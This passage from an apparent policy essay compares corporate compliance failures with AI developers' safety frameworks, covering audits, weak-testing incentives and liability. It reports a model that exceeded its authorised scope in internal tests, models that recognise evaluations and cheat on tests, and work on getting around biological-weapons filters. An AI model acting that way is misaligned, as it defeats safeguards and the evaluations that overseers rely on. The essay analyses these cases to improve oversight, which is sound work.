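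On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began a limited release two days later and restricted access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

In this case OpenAI acted on a possible danger before confirming it, as a safety framework is meant to ensure. But the earlier critique of its framework had noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The company therefore had to decide on safeguards while a valuable model was waiting for release, when it was under the most pressure to make them easy to meet.

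OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is unclear whether the framework required this. Staying within scope is not one of its three tracked categories, but a model with Critical cyber capabilities needs safeguards, and a model that exceeds its scope could defeat them.

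Anthropic has reported some of its own lapses. In October 2024, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That reason was probably fair, but the company relaxed the rule as well as admitting the breach.

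Anthropic grades its own progress on its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic itself set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model from that month to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. The six-week delay is substantial because, by Amodei's account, only a few months often separate the leading American developers. Amodei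 presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, so Anthropic remains free to shorten the next delay if a competitor gets ahead.

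## How far the findings apply to AI developers

Few writers have asked directly whether research on corporate compliance applies to AI developers. Those who come closest mostly draw lessons from past disasters or propose audits like those in other industries. With only about a dozen published safety frameworks, there are too few developers for a convincing statistical comparison of good and bad programmes. The case therefore rests largely on analogy, and on how closely the conditions match:

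| | Cartels | False accounts at Wells Fargo | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a breach profit the firm? | Yes, unless the authorities catch it | Hardly, though managers thought the sales targets behind it did | Often, through an earlier release or cheaper safeguards |
| Do those who decide also control the programme? | Often | Partly: the division's risk officer answered mainly to its head | Largely: senior managers judge the tests and propose changes to the rules |
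| Does finding out raise the firm's liability or costs? | Yes, unless it reports first | Somewhat | Costs, yes; legal liability, less clearly |
| Can outsiders check? | Rarely, because members hide the evidence | Yes, by asking customers | Only in part, since they seldom see unreleased models |
| Is the rule clear? | Yes | Yes | Often not |

Discovering that a model is approaching a capability threshold burdens an AI developer because, as METR notes, the developer must then protect the model's weights and add safeguards.

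On the first three conditions, a developer looks more like a cartel member than like Wells Fargo. But managers in a cartel usually know that they are breaking the law, while a developer's staff may honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer also has more to fear from its own misconduct, because a catastrophe caused by its AI model could ruin the company, whereas a successful cartel harms only its customers.

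### Critics who expect the same failures

The broadest comparison with other industries comes from two researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024), in *Navigating AI Compliance*, studied eleven failures, including the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, the false claims of the blood-testing company Theranos, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They sort failures into three kinds:

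- Institutional: senior managers are not committed to compliance, or do not give it the policies and authority it needs.
- Procedural: the firm has a policy, but its procedures and training don't match it.
- Performance: an employee does not follow a procedure, or an automated system does not work as intended.

They also count a developer's breach of its own policy as a compliance failure, even if the policy was voluntary or confidential.

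The classification is useful because each kind of failure needs a different response. Better training may fix a procedural failure, but it would not have stopped the executives who ran the vitamins cartel. The cases are weaker evidence that AI developers will fail in the same ways. Tkeshelashvili and Saade chose them because they were serious failures, so they don't show how many firms with the same faults avoided disaster. If nine in ten firms put speed before safety, among both those that failed and those that succeeded, knowing that a firm did so would not help predict whether it would fail.

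Other critics focus on how developers write and enforce their own rules. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that two developers could test similar models and reach opposite conclusions. Meta's framework at the time applied safeguards only if a model had every capability that a particular threat required, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had only some of them. Ayobami also notes that Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate protection. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing competition.

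Ayobami wants regulators to set common thresholds and cites bank stress tests as a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the imaginary recessions they used to test their finances. After Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, the Federal Reserve set the scenarios, although banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses. A regulator could similarly define which capabilities are dangerous and leave developers to run the tests.

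Common thresholds would make the rules clearer, but they are hard to write. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing them on expected harm, the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. A model that raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by a tenth of a percentage point would add $100 million of expected harm a year. The same model would add less behind good filters than if anyone could download it, so the threshold has to account for how the developer releases it. The paper proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but notes that important numbers are uncertain. For biological weapons, it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

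Developers would have only a weak incentive to follow even clear rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI would fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed or hard to trace. Price-fixing likewise sets the firm's interests against everyone else's.

### Researchers who think known remedies fit

More hopefully, developers may be able to adopt controls that already work tolerably well elsewhere. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the policy institute RAND studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Firms were less likely to comply when one of these was weak.

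The researchers then rated four approaches to AI security:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval for developers who sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

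These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies, interviews and earlier research, not measurements of how often firms complied. They also concern security against theft, misuse and sabotage, which is easier to inspect than a judgement about how much a model helps a novice.

Even so, most of the voluntary frameworks do not fully meet the four requirements. They set standards, however vague, but provide for little outside verification and almost no enforcement.

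### Following every rule and still failing

Some researchers doubt that compliance is the right focus. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. It draws on the 737 MAX crashes, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

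The phrase in their title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. They held the required reviews before *Challenger*'s last launch, as they had before earlier flights, but the seals failed.

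Something similar could happen at an AI developer. Anthropic already lists models' ability to recognise tests among the limitations of its risk assessment. If a developer reports this limitation for several models and nothing goes wrong, its staff may come to see it as normal, even though the tests are becoming less reliable.

Preventing the release of a dangerous model does differ from preventing a cartel. There is no cartel if every employee obeys competition law, whereas an AI developer's staff have to discover dangers as well as obey the rules. Even if they all follow the company's framework, the company may still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

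Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, may therefore offer a better model. These organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. They treat near misses as warnings, and in an emergency they let the people who know most about the problem make the decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that they spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. It also warns that an organisation can't simply install a safety culture. Culture affects which precautions people consider legitimate, but someone still has to take those precautions.

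This research is difficult to apply to AI. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and soon learns of its mistakes, while an AI developer works with a new system every few months. Nuclear power stations and airlines became reliable under close regulation, so their record does not show that a good culture can replace enforceable rules. A safety culture is also easier to fake than a security certificate, because an outsider has less to check.

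The case studies cannot settle which view is right. Tkeshelashvili and Saade treat the 737 MAX case as a compliance failure, while Barkett and colleagues use it to show the limits of compliance. Both readings are plausible because a better compliance programme might have stopped Boeing from deceiving its regulator but would not necessarily have made its board pay more attention to safety.

### Would a developer gain by testing weakly?

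The most worrying inference from the research on liability is that a developer may prefer weak tests. If a dangerous result obliges the company to add safeguards or delay a release, it can avoid both by not finding the danger. Arlen made a similar argument about firms that monitor their employees.

Invented figures show when this would pay. Suppose a new model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. Strong tests would detect the danger 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 30 per cent. Safeguards would cost the developer $50 million and prevent the harm completely. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause expected harm of $100 million, of which the developer expects to bear only $20 million.

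| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards | 5 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Average cost of safeguards | $22.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Developer's average loss from harm | $1 million | $7 million |
| Developer's total | $23.5 million | $14.5 million |
| Total for society, including all the harm | $27.5 million | $42.5 million |

Weak tests save the developer $9 million on average but cost society $15 million. They stop being profitable if the developer expects to lose more than $50 million by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, because it would want the safeguards anyway. A developer therefore has the strongest incentive to test weakly when it regards safeguards as a burden and expects other people to suffer most of the harm.

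Courts could counter this by holding developers liable for harm from dangers they should have tested for, which would raise the $20 million in the example. A law or framework can also require particular tests. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies have reason to shape the tests that regulators will use, and that outside testers may make theirs too easy to win business. The paper suggests that governments and philanthropists pay for some of the work.

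A developer gains less from weak tests when outside evaluators may find what it missed. However, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that these evaluators often share one access point with other testers and reach its usage limits before they can test a model thoroughly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models were also starting to cheat more in tests.

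Evaluators also need access to a version of the model without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what some older models knew about dangerous chemistry with how often they helped with dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A tester who looked only at refusals would have missed how much o1 knew, and that knowledge would matter if someone got around its safeguards or stole its weights. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to test models before developers add safeguards.

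Many employees of AI developers also want to know what their models can do, and some joined to work on safety. A company that sells cybersecurity tools has a commercial reason to measure its models' hacking skills. But if the allegations by Meta's former researchers are true, a company can employ people who want to investigate harm and still stop them from asking the most important questions.

What happens when a test result is unclear may matter more than any of these. Weak tests help a developer avoid safeguards if the safeguards apply only when tests prove that a model is dangerous. If safeguards apply unless tests rule out the danger, a developer with a safe model needs good tests to avoid them. Developers have sometimes followed this stricter rule, as when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model reached that level. But a developer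 could still choose an easy test and claim that it rules out the danger, so someone else should decide how demanding the test must be.

There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has deliberately tested a model weakly to avoid a threshold. The nearest case is the dispute over the same OpenAI model's safeguards, which depended on whether the model could work independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believed that it could not, but had no robust test that could have shown otherwise. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put the required safeguards in place, Fortune reported.

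A missing or weak test often has an innocent explanation, because a model's abilities are hard to measure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic confirms that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

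Researchers could look for better evidence by comparing developers' results with independent tests of the same models. If developers often placed models just below a threshold and outsiders placed them above it, that would be suspicious. A version of Garrett and Mitchell's blind tests might also work. An outside group could train a model to hide a harmless skill, then see whether a developer's testers found it. This would expose weak testing whatever its cause, though it would not reveal anyone's motives.

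### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks a company's controls from the inside but reports to the board. In 2023, Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, was among the first to propose one for AI developers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options in more detail. Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Of the three, checks on models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest.

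Internal audit addresses the kind of failure that left Wells Fargo's board uninformed. An auditor who reports directly to the board could tell it that the developer had skipped a test or overruled its safety staff. Few developers seemed to have such an auditor in 2025. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies complied with their frameworks as a whole.

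But Wells Fargo had internal auditors too, and they did not prevent the scandal. Auditors can also do little if the board won't challenge a powerful founder. Timing is another problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer that audits once a year would release three models between audits.

### Outside compliance reviews

A third-party compliance review is more independent. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, expect such reviews to make developers follow their frameworks more closely. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and think staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. A credible review could also show competitors that a developer is keeping its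 promises, which matters because several frameworks let a company take account of its rivals' conduct.

The benefit depends heavily on how thorough the review is. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions, of which the least and most demanding are:

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accountancy firm | An accountancy firm with technical experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, and technical systems |
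| Effect of a breach | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version might help a company that has never had a review, but it could easily become cosmetic, because a developer could fail the review, change nothing and truthfully announce that an outsider had reviewed its compliance. Facebook's privacy assessments went further and still failed to detect the misuse of its users' data.

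Even the comprehensive version checks only whether a company keeps its own rules. A developer could therefore pass by promising very little, unless a separate review assesses whether the framework is adequate. Reviewers also need access to sensitive information, which creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Access controls can reduce the risk, but companies may still use it as a reason to show reviewers less. Employees may also censor themselves, as some did at General Motors.

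### Protection for companies that disclose what they find

Some proposals are meant to limit the consequences of bad findings for companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour, a rule that would reduce or waive penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, much like the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy. The rule would not cover serious violations or bad faith.

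*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives a reason to expect that developers will need such encouragement. It reports that, in cyber insurance, companies sometimes hide investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which keeps others from learning how the attack happened. It recommends letting companies report incidents anonymously to a government database, but opposes blanket immunity for any company that obtains a certificate.

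*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes something closer to that kind of immunity. Developers that joined its certification scheme would not have to pay damages when users misused their models, though they would still have to obey other laws. This would encourage developers to join, but, like compliance credit, it could reward cosmetic programmes. A narrower version would limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, so developers would remain liable for the catastrophes the frameworks are meant to prevent.

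Legal protection can remove only some of the reasons a developer has to avoid finding dangers. In the invented example, the developer avoids strong tests because safeguards cost $50 million, not because it fears a fine. A safe harbour would encourage a developer to admit that it had missed a deadline or lost control of an agent, but it would do much less to encourage a search for capabilities that could delay the next release.

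### Whistleblowers and personal penalties

Rewards for whistleblowers and penalties for individual executives have received less attention in the debate about AI developers, so the case for them rests mainly on experience with cartels. Both address misconduct by the people in charge of the compliance programme, which is the failure audits handle worst.

Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection in their model of government-enforced standards, and California already protects some employees of AI developers. A reward would also compensate employees for the risk to their careers. It would have to be large, because AI researchers are highly paid and may own valuable shares in the company. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 20 per cent of the fine would get at most only $200,000 per violation.

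Employees also need rules that are clear enough for them to report a breach. An employee who knows that a manager deleted a test result has a strong case, but one who thinks that a model gave "meaningful" help with a weapon, when the company decided otherwise, is only disagreeing with the company's judgement.

Personal penalties would suit clear offences, such as lying to a regulator about test results, because executives could not pass the penalties on to shareholders. But penalising executives for releasing a model they knew was dangerous would give them a reason to avoid finding out whether it was. The law could avoid this by punishing executives who fail to carry out a required test or conceal its results, while sparing those who report bad news promptly.

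### Would cheaper compliance help?

AI may soon do much of the compliance work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to test other models for dangerous abilities, monitor for security incidents, train employees and file reports with regulators. Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would reduce the risk of burdening developers too early, and would particularly help smaller companies that cannot afford large compliance departments. Some costs would remain, such as the cost of physically guarding data centres, which software cannot do.

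Shortages of staff and time do explain some compliance failures. Wachovia limited its money-laundering alerts because it had too few staff, and Anthropic spaced out its evaluations to avoid rushed work. Cheap, reliable AI reviewers could have helped with both. If regulators used the same tools, they could also inspect developers more often.

But the cost of compliance was not why Roche's executives ran a cartel, and Wells Fargo kept its targets because it feared losing sales, not to save on training. A developer that tests weakly to avoid a delay has a similar motive. In the invented example, weak tests are profitable even though the calculation leaves out the cost of testing, so making tests free would not change the developer's choice.

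Automation could even make cosmetic compliance easier, since software that can write an accurate risk report can also write an impressive report about a poor test. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could accept properly implemented AI compliance tools as evidence that a company has complied. Accepting this evidence is risky unless regulators check what the tools find, because a company could install good software and ignore its warnings.

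Their trigger may also come too late when applied to AI developers. A system that can evaluate other models, look for their weaknesses and help correct them can already do a good deal of AI research. If lawmakers wait for such a system before requiring safety tests, the tests may become compulsory only after AI has begun to speed up its own development.
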